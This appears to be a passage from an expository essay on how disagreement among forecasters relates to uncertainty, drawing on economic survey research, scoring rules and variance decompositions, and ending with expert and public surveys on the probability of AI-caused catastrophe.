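Market prices can fill some of that gap for very short horizons. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, used prices from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens. Its inflation contracts cover a range of thresholds, such as monthly inflation above 0.2% or above 0.3%, so their prices together imply a whole distribution. After inflation came in 0.1 percentage points above the consensus, the implied probability that the next reading would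 exceed 0.3% rose by about 4.7 percentage points, holding the current consensus constant. These probabilities also helped predict high readings when the market's average forecast was close to the consensus. They show the direction of the risk, which the spread of point forecasts cannot, but only for the next month's figure.

*Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In its model, people receive imperfect private signals about the economy, and forecast errors grow when either the economy's shocks become larger or the signals become noisier. Larger shocks reduce disagreement because everyone notices them, while noisier signals increase it. A rise in uncertainty therefore suggests larger shocks if disagreement falls, and noisier signals if disagreement rises.

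One study measured disagreement with five questions from the University of Michigan's monthly survey of American consumers, such as whether business conditions are better or worse than a year ago. For each question, the index is 1 minus the gap between the shares answering "better" and "worse". If 45% say better and 40% say worse, it is 0.95. If 10% say better and 75% say worse, it is 0.35. In monthly data up to 2020, increases in "agreed" uncertainty preceded large and lasting falls in industrial production and employment. Increases in "disagreed" uncertainty preceded a brief rise and no fall.

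The index records only whether people think things are getting better or worse, so consumers who all say "worse" count as agreeing even if some expect a mild slowdown and others a depression. Gambetti and colleagues therefore distinguish it from disagreement among professional forecasters. In recessions, consumers tend to agree more, while professionals disagree more about growth. If consumer disagreement were used to measure uncertainty, uncertainty would often appear to fall in a recession.

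## Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters on a panel would all give the same forecast if they had the same information, used the same correct model of the economy and aimed only for accuracy. When their forecasts differ, at least one of these conditions has failed, and what the spread implies about uncertainty depends on which. Forecasters may have seen different data, hold different beliefs about how the economy works, or face different consequences when they are wrong. They may also have identical beliefs but answer the question differently.

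### Different or outdated information

In December 2002, the middle half of economists' forecasts put inflation in 2003 between 1.5 and 2.5%, while the middle half of consumers' forecasts ran from 0 to 5%. *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers, 2004) found that disagreement within each group nevertheless rose and fell together. The correlation between disagreement in the University of Michigan's consumer survey and disagreement in the Livingston survey of economists was 0.81, which suggests that people in both groups disagree for similar reasons.

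One possible reason is that some people have outdated information. Following the news takes time and effort, so in the "sticky-information" model that Mankiw and Reis had developed earlier, people update their forecasts only occasionally. Suppose everyone forecasts inflation of 2%, and then news arrives that would lead anyone who studied it to forecast 4%. If each person has a one-in-four chance of updating each quarter, the panel's forecasts change as follows.

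| Quarters since the news | Share who have updated | Consensus forecast (%) | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 44% | 2.9 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 68% | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 90% | 3.8 | 0.60 |

Disagreement in this model depends on how much has changed recently, not on how hard the future is to predict. It is high after a big piece of news, even if the news settles the matter, and close to zero after a long quiet period, even if a large shock could come at any time.

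The model also implies that the consensus forecast moves too slowly. In the first quarter it rises by 0.5 points, and if inflation turns out to be 4%, the remaining error is 1.5 points in the same direction. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko designed a test for this pattern that regresses the error of the consensus on its latest revision. A positive slope means that the consensus did not move far enough. As Clements and colleagues explain, the slope should also be positive if everyone updates constantly but sees only an imprecise private signal, as in the signal model described earlier. Each forecaster is right to give a noisy signal limited weight. Averaging the forecasts cancels the noise, but the average still moves too little because every forecaster adjusted only partway.

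The evidence from consensus forecasts supports models of this kind. Mankiw and colleagues found that about half of the previous year's error persisted in the next year's median forecast, and concluded that sticky information broadly matches many of the patterns in disagreement. They also compared the forecasts of outside economists with those of Federal Reserve policymakers in the early 1980s, when the Fed under Paul Volcker was forcing inflation down. Disagreement among the outsiders rose, but the range of forecasts inside the Fed stayed largely constant. Perhaps the outsiders disagreed about what the Fed would do next, which its policymakers knew more about. The policymakers may also have wanted to appear united, since the Fed published the range of their forecasts.

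Outdated information is a less convincing explanation for disagreement among professionals, who follow the economy for a living. *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs, 2026) found that the two most important news releases for their short-term revisions were the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate. Anyone can look up both figures as soon as they come out. Professionals' disagreements are therefore more likely to come from how they interpret the data than from which data they have.

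### Different models and prior beliefs

Information about the present helps in forecasting the near future but is little help with the distant future. If forecasters disagreed mainly because they had different information, they should disagree less about the distant future than the near future. If they disagreed mainly about what growth or inflation is normal in the long run, they should disagree more about the distant future.

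In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) used this contrast to separate the two causes. They took forecasts of US growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008 from Consensus Economics, which polls private forecasters monthly. About 26 forecasters answered in a typical month, and each target year had 24 rounds of forecasts. The table gives the average standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points.

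| Months before the end of the target year | GDP growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Disagreement was greatest at the longest horizons. Patton and Timmermann fitted a model in which each forecaster combines a forecast based on current data with a personal belief about the long-run average, and gives the belief more weight at longer horizons. When they required all forecasters to hold the same long-run belief, the model could reproduce the spread in growth forecasts only at the very shortest horizons. When they instead gave all forecasters the same signals, the model fitted almost as well as it did without either restriction.

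They concluded that differences in information are not a major source of disagreement. The evidence for this is stronger for growth than for inflation. By their estimates, only about 6% of a change in the persistent part of monthly growth remains after 24 months, compared with about 63% for inflation. Differences in how forecasters read current inflation could therefore still matter two years ahead. The estimate of how much inflation signals differ also has a standard error about 29 times as large as the estimate, and a statistical test rejected the inflation model as a whole. In particular, forecasters disagreed more about inflation in the last few months of the year than the model could explain.

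Forecasters can disagree about the long run even when they all use the same model. In a 2016 paper on what they called "fundamental disagreement", Philippe Andrade and co-authors showed that this can happen when the long-run average drifts and nobody can observe it directly. Each forecaster then has to estimate it from imperfect data, and the estimates differ.

Disagreement that comes from different long-run beliefs is only a partial measure of uncertainty. If one forecaster thinks inflation settles at 2% and another thinks 3%, they can't both be right, and the gap between them reflects uncertainty that both their histograms may leave out. But the gap doesn't necessarily widen when larger shocks become likely. It can widen in a recession if forecasters rely more on their own beliefs and less on current data, which is how Patton and Timmermann interpret their results for growth. Their estimates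 imply that when the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds doubles, the variance across growth forecasts rises by about a third. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, likewise found that the interquartile range of forecasts for output, unemployment and similar variables widens by about 40% in recessions.

### Different costs of being wrong

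Two forecasters with identical beliefs may report different numbers if they differ in which errors they most want to avoid. An adviser to bondholders might rather forecast inflation too high than too low, because unexpected inflation erodes the value of bonds. Economists including Carlos Capistrán and Allan Timmermann attribute some disagreement to such differences.

In a 2007 paper cited by Clements and colleagues, Patton and Timmermann showed that, under certain conditions, the best forecast for someone with unequal costs is

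fᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢσᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecaster's own distribution. The number φᵢ is positive if forecasting too low is more costly and negative if forecasting too high is. Suppose three forecasters all expect inflation of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1, and their values of φ are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. They forecast 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0%, so their disagreement is 0.5. If the standard deviation doubles to 2, they forecast 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5%, and disagreement doubles too.

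In this case disagreement would be an excellent proxy for changes in uncertainty, even though the forecasters agree about the economy. The weak correlations in the European surveys suggest that asymmetric loss, where forecasters treat errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, is not the main cause of disagreement there. More direct tests on the American survey give conflicting results. Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Timmermann found that fewer forecasters appear irrational once the test allows for asymmetric loss. But asymmetric loss should also push people's point forecasts away from the means of their own histograms, and Michael Clements found little evidence that it explains the gaps between the two.

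Forecasters may also care how they compare with their colleagues. Those who want to avoid being wrong alone will move towards the consensus, while someone trying to attract clients may prefer a bold forecast that will be remembered if it comes true. The first motive reduces disagreement and the second increases it, though neither changes what anyone knows. Both should be weaker in the American and ECB surveys, where individual replies are anonymous, than in polls that publish names.

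### Noise in the answers

Some of the spread comes from how people fill in the form. Forecasters with identical histograms may give different point forecasts because some report the mean and others the median or mode. Engelberg, Manski and Williams worked out how far this could explain mismatches between people's point forecasts and their histograms by calculating the limits that each histogram sets on its mean, median and mode. For example, if a forecaster puts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on inflation of 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5%, the mean must lie between 2.7%, with all the probability at the bottom of each bin, and 3.7%, with all of it at the top.

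When a point forecast in the American survey fell outside all three sets of limits, it was usually more optimistic than the forecaster's histogram, predicting lower inflation or higher growth. Choosing a different average cannot explain those cases. The point forecasts may be biased, or the forecasters may have been slower to revise their histograms than their point forecasts.

Rounding matters less for point forecasts, because professionals round them much less than consumers do. If everyone rounds to the nearest tenth of a point, the rounding errors have a variance of about 0.1²/12, or 0.0008. In Patton and Timmermann's data, that is less than 1% of the variance across growth forecasts made a year ahead, but about 17% of the variance across those made one month ahead. Professionals do seem to round their probabilities. Clements compared the chance of a fall in output that forecasters stated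 in the American survey with the same person's histogram for growth, and found that about one in three pairs of answers was inconsistent. Allowing for plausible rounding reduced this to one in four.

The questions also don't specify which version of the official data to predict. Statistical offices revise most figures, occasionally by large amounts. Estimates of the annualized growth of US residential investment in the third quarter of 1976 began below 3%, rose to nearly 16% and ended at about −5%. Forecasters could hardly have anticipated revisions like these, but when revisions are partly predictable, two people predicting different releases will give different forecasts.

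This kind of noise adds to disagreement whether the economy is calm or turbulent, so it does not make disagreement a better guide to uncertainty. The noise matters most when forecasters otherwise agree.

### The same people stay contrarian

Forecasters who are far from the consensus in one year tend to be far from it several years later, which would not happen if disagreement came only from random delays in updating or random errors in private signals. In *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, Clements (2022) ranked the 50 most frequent respondents to the American survey between 1990 and 2017 by how far their forecasts of output, consumption and investment were from the consensus, separately for each half of the period. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.55, both for the current quarter and for a year ahead.

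Patton and Timmermann found that forecasters' optimism and pessimism also persist. In forecasts of growth made up to a year before the end of the target year, 63% of the forecasters in the most optimistic third were in that third again the following year, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

In the ECB survey, forecasters' levels of confidence persist even more than their tendency to differ from the rest of the panel. Rich and Tracy sorted the panel into four equal groups for each quarter, first by the width of each person's histogram and then by the average distance between that person's point forecast and everyone else's. They also measured how much of the variation in each measure came from fixed differences between forecasters and how much came from the date.

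| Measure | Variable | Highest group who stayed there next quarter | Variation due to the forecaster | Variation due to the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Growth | 75% | 48% | 8% |
| Uncertainty | Inflation | 77% | 46% | 11% |
| Uncertainty | Unemployment | 74% | 39% | 12% |
| Distance from others | Growth | 33% | 6% | 44% |
| Distance from others | Inflation | 42% | 9% | 29% |
| Distance from others | Unemployment | 41% | 8% | 36% |

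Chance alone would keep 25% of forecasters in the highest group. Some persistence from one quarter to the next is unsurprising, because successive year-ahead forecasts cover many of the same months. That overlap can hardly explain Clements's result, because he ranks forecasters by their averages over two successive periods of about 13 years each.

The simplest information-delay models assume that all forecasters are equally likely to update or receive equally good signals, so they do not predict that some will regularly be far from the consensus or persistently optimistic. If economists let some forecasters in these models update less often than others, the slow updaters would regularly be far from the consensus, but above it when inflation is falling and below it when inflation is rising. A forecaster who is optimistic year after year more probably has a different view of what is normal.

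Clements found that forecasters further from the consensus were less accurate, which counts against another possible explanation, that contrarians have better private information. The rank correlation between distance from the consensus and squared error was above 0.9 for the current quarter and about 0.8 for a year ahead. This correlation is partly arithmetic, as with the similar finding in the ECB survey.

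Clements also asked whether contrarians simply repeat the same mistakes. He estimated how each person's past forecasts had differed from the outcomes, and used the result to correct that person's next forecast. If someone's high forecasts had usually been too high, for example, he lowered their next high forecast. The corrections reduced disagreement about current-quarter output by 18%, but disagreement about output a year ahead by only 4%. Forecasters who were contrarian in the first half of the period still tended to be contrarian in the second.

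### When the panel changes

If some forecasters' answers are always far from the others', disagreement depends on who responds. In the earlier panel with an outlier, the inflation forecasts are 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.6%, so the consensus is 2.4% and the standard deviation is 0.71. If the forecaster at 3.6% misses the next round and the other four repeat their answers, the consensus falls to 2.1% and the standard deviation to 0.26. The interquartile range falls only from 0.4 to 0.3.

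Reported uncertainty has the same problem, because nearly half of its variation in the ECB's survey of growth and inflation forecasts comes from fixed differences between forecasters. If the forecasters with the widest histograms stop answering, average individual uncertainty falls.

In a 2011 paper, Engelberg, Manski and Williams argued that researchers can ignore such changes only if the organisers recruit at random from a stable population and panelists' decisions to answer are unrelated to their beliefs. Otherwise, they recommend calculating limits on the consensus by assuming that absent forecasters' revisions fell within the range of those made by forecasters who answered both times. In the example, none of the other four forecasters revised, so the absent forecaster stays at 3.6% and the consensus at 2.4%. If the four had revised by between −0.1 and +0.2 points, the missing forecast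 would lie between 3.5 and 3.8%, and the limits on the consensus would be only 0.06 points apart.

Forecasters often miss survey rounds, and probably not at random. More than 130 have taken part in the ECB survey since it began, and over half do not participate regularly (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026, *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*). Those who answer more often tend to make smaller errors.

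Johnson and colleagues propose a way to keep the pooled distribution from jumping when the set of respondents changes. They use the replies that did arrive and the relationships between forecasters to estimate a probability distribution for each missing forecast, then average over the possibilities. In the example, if the absent forecaster had usually been well above the others, the method would still give some weight to high inflation. The usual practice is to drop absent forecasters and average the rest, which in effect assumes that their views no longer matter. Another is to reuse their last answers, which ignores any news since.

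On the ECB's inflation data, this method forecast more accurately than a simple average and produced better calibrated distributions, especially when turnover was high. The main test used only the 16 most frequent respondents among forecasters with enough early replies. The method may work less well for people who answer rarely, because there is less data on how they relate to the others.

Turnover among forecasters probably affects changes in disagreement between rounds more than its average level. In the Consensus Economics data, about 5% of forecasters dropped out each month, yet Patton and Timmermann found very similar disagreement with and without new entrants. A researcher who sees a sudden change can check whether turnover caused it by recalculating the spread using only those who answered both rounds.

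### Would they still differ after sharing their evidence?

To understand why experts disagree, it helps to ask whether they would still disagree if they shared all their evidence. If they would then agree, the disagreement came from scattered or outdated information, and its size indicates how much sharing that information would improve their forecasts. In the signal model, when public and private information are equally precise, each forecaster has an error variance of 0.5 and disagreement is 0.25. If 40 forecasters pooled their private signals, disagreement would fall to zero and the error variance to 1/41, or about 0.02.

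If forecasters would still differ after sharing all their information, they probably have different models or prior beliefs. If one thinks inflation will settle at 2% and another at 3%, they can share all their data and still be a percentage point apart in their long-run forecasts. More discussion will not necessarily bring them closer, though years of outcomes might. Before concluding that their models or priors differ, one should ask both for full probability distributions, because people with the same beliefs may report different numbers for the reasons given above.

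Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior beliefs cannot rationally keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. *Disagreement on Inflation*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies similar reasoning to the findings of Mankiw and colleagues. It treats ordinary people's disagreement about inflation as harmless, because people who never discuss inflation do not know that they disagree, and only known disagreement strongly suggests bias. Professional forecasters, by contrast, can look up the panel's forecasts every quarter, so those who have been contrarian for a decade presumably know that they disagree and have not been persuaded.

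The test works only if forecasters exchange data and reasons, not just their numbers. Otherwise some may move towards the group to avoid standing out, and their agreement will look like learning. Collecting the revised forecasts privately reduces that risk. Even genuine agreement does not rule out a common shock. But researchers can run the test without waiting for an outcome, so it is useful for questions that may not resolve for decades, such as the risk from AI.

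## Disagreement about the probability of a single event

Estimates of AI risk are usually probabilities of a single event that will either happen or not, so results about inflation and growth don't carry over to them unchanged. A forecaster who gives the event a 10% chance has stated a complete density forecast, because the other 90% is the probability that it doesn't happen. So researchers have no separate histogram whose width they could compare with the spread of the panel's estimates.

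### The recession question

The American survey has included a question of this kind since 1968. Panelists give the chance that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* define it. The Philadelphia Fed's *Are we in a recession* calls the mean answer for the next quarter the "anxious index". For most variables the bank's quarterly report gives only medians or averages, but for this question it also shows how many panelists' answers fell in each range. The table gives these counts for two of the five quarters in the May 2026 round, from the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026* (2026). In that round, 24 of the 33 panelists answered the question.

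| Stated chance of a fall in GDP | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 11 | 4 |
| 11–20% | 7 | 7 |
| 21–30% | 2 | 11 |
| 31–40% | 2 | 0 |
| 41–50% | 1 | 2 |
| 71–80% | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| Median | 15.0% | 22.9% |

With each answer placed at the midpoint of its range, the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points for the current quarter and 11 for the quarter a year later. Most of the difference comes from one panelist who gave a chance of 71–80%. Without that answer, the current-quarter figure falls to 12, so the panelists still agreed at least as closely about the quarter a year away as about the current one.

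Yet such forecasts have been far less accurate a year ahead. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lahiri and Wang (2006) compared the panel's mean probabilities with what happened from 1968 to 2004, when GDP fell in 20 quarters, or 14% of the total. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The last column shows how much lower the panel's score was than the score from always forecasting 14%.

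| Quarters ahead | Mean probability when GDP fell | Mean probability when it did not | Improvement over always saying 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 14% | 36% |
| 1 | 38% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 26% | 17% | 5% |
| 3 | 19% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 18% | 18% | −5% |

Four quarters ahead, the panel gave the same average probability of a GDP decline whether or not one was going to occur. Standard calibration tests still detected no miscalibration at any horizon, because a panel that always stays near the long-run frequency of declines is roughly calibrated even if it can't predict which quarters will have one. Lahiri and Wang (2013), in *Evaluating probability forecasts for GDP declines using alternative methodologies*, again found significant skill only up to two quarters ahead.

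Lahiri and Wang averaged the panel's answers before scoring them, so they did not test whether a wider spread goes with larger errors. But they suggest that the spread can be narrow when nobody knows much, because forecasters without useful evidence tend to fall back on the long-run frequency, which is about the same for everyone.

### Splitting the variance of a yes-or-no outcome

If forecaster i gives the event a probability pᵢ, the variance of the outcome according to that forecaster is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is largest, at 0.25, when the forecaster says 50%, and zero when the forecaster is certain either way. Let m be the mean of the N probabilities. Then

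average individual variance = (1/N) Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = m − (1/N) Σpᵢ²

disagreement = (1/N) Σpᵢ² − m².

When we add the two, the sums of squares cancel and leave m − m². Therefore

m(1 − m) = average individual variance + disagreement.

This is Wallis's decomposition for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. Machine-learning researchers use the same split when it is uncertain what probability a model should assign. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) labels the variance of the possible probabilities "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and the rest "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance.

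The total uncertainty depends only on the mean forecast. For example, it is the same for a unanimous panel of ten people who all say 10% and a split panel in which nine people say 1% and one says 91%, because both panels have a mean of 10%.

| | Unanimous panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 10% | 10% |
| Average individual variance | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.073 |
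| Total variance | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Disagreement among inflation forecasts widens the pooled distribution, but here it only takes up a larger share of a fixed total. Someone who averages the forecasts to get a single probability will therefore use 10% in both cases. In the May 2026 answers for the current quarter, the total was 0.147, and disagreement made up about a fifth of it.

The split also undermines the economists' proxy, which assumes that disagreement rises with individual uncertainty. If the mean stays the same, any increase in disagreement is matched by an equal fall in average individual variance. A comparison of panels with similar means will therefore show less individual uncertainty where there is more disagreement. Disagreement and individual uncertainty can still rise together when the mean changes. If everyone on a panel says 1% and half of them then move to 40%, disagreement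 rises from 0 to 0.038 and average individual variance from 0.01 to 0.125.

### What it is worth to find out who is right

The split panel's disagreement doesn't change the pooled probability, but it suggests that further investigation might be worthwhile. Suppose that exactly one of the ten forecasters has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be that person. Someone who can't tell which one is right should say 10%, for an expected squared error of 0.09. Someone who finds out will say either 1% or 91%, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.017. The reduction of 0.073 equals the panel's disagreement, measured as the variance of the ten forecasts. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the general result that the variance of the possible probabilities equals the expected reduction in squared error from learning the true one.

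The gain also affects practical decisions. Suppose the event would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 5 would prevent it. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 10, so the precaution is worth buying whichever panel gave the estimate. The unanimous panel has no disagreement to resolve, but with the split panel it would be better to find out who is right before deciding. Nine times in ten the answer would be 1%, and the expected loss without the precaution would be only 1. One time in ten the answer would be 91%, and buying the precaution would cost 5. The average cost is then 1.4 instead of 5, so it is worth paying up to 3.6 for the answer.

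Disagreement also matters when the same dispute applies to several events. Two independent events that each have a 10% chance both happen 1% of the time. If the events instead share a probability that is either 1% or 91%, as in the split panel, both happen 8.3% of the time.

These calculations assume that somebody on the panel is right and that research can identify that person in time. If all ten are wrong, identifying the best of them is less useful. If no evidence will settle the matter before the event, the disagreement has no practical value, however large it is.

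### A minimum for the average error

Engle's identity applies here with the outcome y equal to 0 or 1:

average Brier score = (m − y)² + disagreement.

The average score therefore can't be lower than the disagreement, whether or not the event happens. In the split panel, this minimum is 0.073. The actual average is 0.083 if the event doesn't happen and 0.883 if it does, compared with 0.01 and 0.81 in the unanimous panel. The pooled forecast of 10% gets the same score in both panels, so the extra disagreement makes the average member less accurate without changing the accuracy of the consensus.

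*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that in forecasts of output at current prices, groups with more diverse estimates tended to have larger collective errors. This is consistent with the identity because the average individual error rises along with the diversity.

One outcome says little about whether a probability was reasonable, since an event with a true chance of 10% still happens one time in ten. But the identity also works without the outcome. Let q be the probability that all the available evidence supports. Then

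average of (pᵢ − q)² = (m − q)² + disagreement.

The typical (root-mean-square) distance of the panel's answers from q is therefore at least their standard deviation, which can be calculated before the outcome is known. For the split panel, that is 27 percentage points. Whatever q is, either the people at 1% or the person at 91% must be at least 45 points away from it.

The result assumes there is one right probability, q, given all the evidence. Some philosophers and statisticians deny this and hold that two people can reasonably draw different probabilities from the same facts. Even if q exists, a forecaster far from it may have reasoned well from part of the evidence. That explanation is less convincing when the relevant news has had time to spread. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 yes-or-no geopolitical questions. Individual experts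 sometimes disagreed strongly even when a question was about to close.

Agreement does not guarantee that forecasts are close to q. When disagreement is zero, their average squared distance from q is still (m − q)². If every forecaster says 10% and the evidence supports 60%, they are all 50 percentage points too low.

Forecasters can agree on a number that none of them would keep after sharing their evidence. Suppose two people both start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that divides the odds by nine. Each then forecasts 10%. Together their evidence supports odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. If both had read the same report, 10% would still be right. Someone who sees only the forecasts can't tell the two cases apart, and averaging gives 10% in both.

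*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) combines forecasters' probabilities using a model of how much of their information they have in common. The paper applies this approach to predictions of 123 events by 44 "super-forecasters", who were chosen for their earlier results in a forecasting tournament. Because such events resolve within months or years, researchers can check a method of combining forecasts against the outcomes, but they have no similar record for a one-off event.

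### Probabilities and odds

The size of a disagreement depends on the scale used to measure it. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but their odds, 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, differ by a factor of about 10. The odds for 50% and 91% differ by the same factor.

Changing the scale can reverse which of two panels disagrees more.

| Panel | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Higher odds divided by lower odds |
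|---|---|---|
| Half say 0.1%, half say 1% | 0.45 | 10.1 |
| Half say 40%, half say 60% | 10 | 2.25 |

Odds are the better scale for measuring how much evidence separates two people, because evidence multiplies odds. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't would move someone from 0.1% to about 1%. Whether a disagreement affects a decision depends on the cost of acting. If the event would cause a loss of 100, people at 0.1% and 1% will disagree about whether to buy a precaution that costs 0.5, but people at 40% and 60% will both buy it. If the precaution costs 50, only the people at 40% and 60% will disagree.

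The Brier score is based on differences in probability, so it barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the score is flawed as a general way to compare yes-or-no forecasts, and rare events show why someone might prefer another. The logarithmic score, one alternative, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that score, forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds about the same expected penalty as forecasting 42% when the true probability is 50%. Under the Brier score, the error at 42% adds about 80 times as much as the error at 0.1%.

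The choice of scale also affects the pooled probability. The split panel's mean is 10%, but its median is 1%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 2%. The unanimous panel gives 10% by all three methods, so only the mean gives the two panels the same pooled probability. The median of a divided panel can hide a minority who think the event is very likely.

### How firmly a probability is held

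Two people can both give an event a 10% probability and revise it by very different amounts after the same news. Suppose the first bases the figure on 10 similar cases, 1 of which ended badly, and the second on 1,000 cases, 100 of which did. If the next case ends badly and each recalculates the frequency with the new case, the first person moves to 18% and the second to 10.1%. Before the news, both assigned the outcome the same variance, 0.09.

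A forecaster could describe the difference only by giving a distribution over possible probabilities, which *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls a second-order distribution. Someone might be 90% sure that the right probability is 1% and otherwise think it is 91%. They would report 10%, and the variance split would apply to their own beliefs just as it does to the split panel. If all ten members of the unanimous panel thought this way, their disagreement would be zero, but finding out which view was right would be worth as much as it was for the split panel.

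The recession question partly avoids the problem, because a fall in GDP is one end of a range of possible growth rates. If growth follows a normal curve, a growth forecast of 2% and a 16% chance of a fall imply a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With a 2.3% chance of a fall, the standard deviation would be about 1 point. Clements's *Consensus and uncertainty* uses the survey's recession probabilities to construct a quarterly measure of uncertainty about output growth. But this measure doesn't show how firmly a forecaster holds the 16%, and the method can't be applied to the many one-off events with no underlying quantity that forecasters also predict.

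People may answer "20%" because they can't settle on a precise probability or because they are rounding to keep their answer simple. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari draw this distinction and suggest using each person's pattern of answers to replace a rounded number with a range. For someone who always answers in multiples of 10, 20% might become 15–25%.

In *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, Clements (2021) found that more than half of the panel's probabilities for the current quarter were multiples of 10. He found little evidence that forecasters rounded more when they were more uncertain, although a model adapted from research on consumers gave some support for this. Forecasters who rounded more were less accurate, but in his simulations, rounding itself accounted for little of the difference. The forecasters could have given more accurate probabilities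 by calculating them from their own growth forecasts.

For a single decision that can't wait, how firmly a forecaster holds a probability may not matter, because the expected loss depends only on the probability. Firmness matters when someone can wait for more evidence or has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. The forecaster at 91% in the split panel may have seen something decisive or may be guessing. Researchers could measure firmness by asking forecasters for a range around their probability, or for the probability they would give after seeing a specified piece of evidence. Someone who would drop from 91% to 20% after one disappointing experiment holds the 91% much less firmly than someone who would drop to 88%.

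## How far AI risk estimates differ, and what accounts for it

The typical answer in surveys about AI risk ranges from about one in a thousand to about one in two, depending on the survey. This is partly because respondents disagree about the future, and partly because respondents to different surveys were very different kinds of people, were asked about different events and gave their answers in different formats.

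### What experts said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. The panel's 339 experts come from universities, AI companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also puts its questions to members of the public and to a group of "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in an earlier tournament on geopolitical events.

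Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, which it defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

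| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

The panel's answers to other questions suggest that the experts differed widely around these medians. When Murphy and colleagues asked how much of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of the experts said more than half and another quarter said less than 10%. Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. For American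 GDP forecasts, the averages that Lahiri and Sheng found imply that disagreement accounts for only about 23%. Relative to how unsure each of them is, AI experts therefore seem to disagree more than economists do about next year's growth.

### Different definitions of catastrophe

The same panel gave a much higher probability to a much less severe event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

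Another 2026 study produced much higher estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's replies between rounds. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, if companies and other organisations stay on their current course. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less.

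But the Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The threshold for deaths in the institute's question, a tenth of the world's population, is more than 800 million people, or about 800 times as high. A large enough cyberattack would count in the Delphi study even if nobody died. Because the definitions differ this much, one person could consistently give both answers.

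### Percentages, odds and votes

The format of the answer can matter even more than the definition. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times smaller, when they completed the phrase "1 in X".

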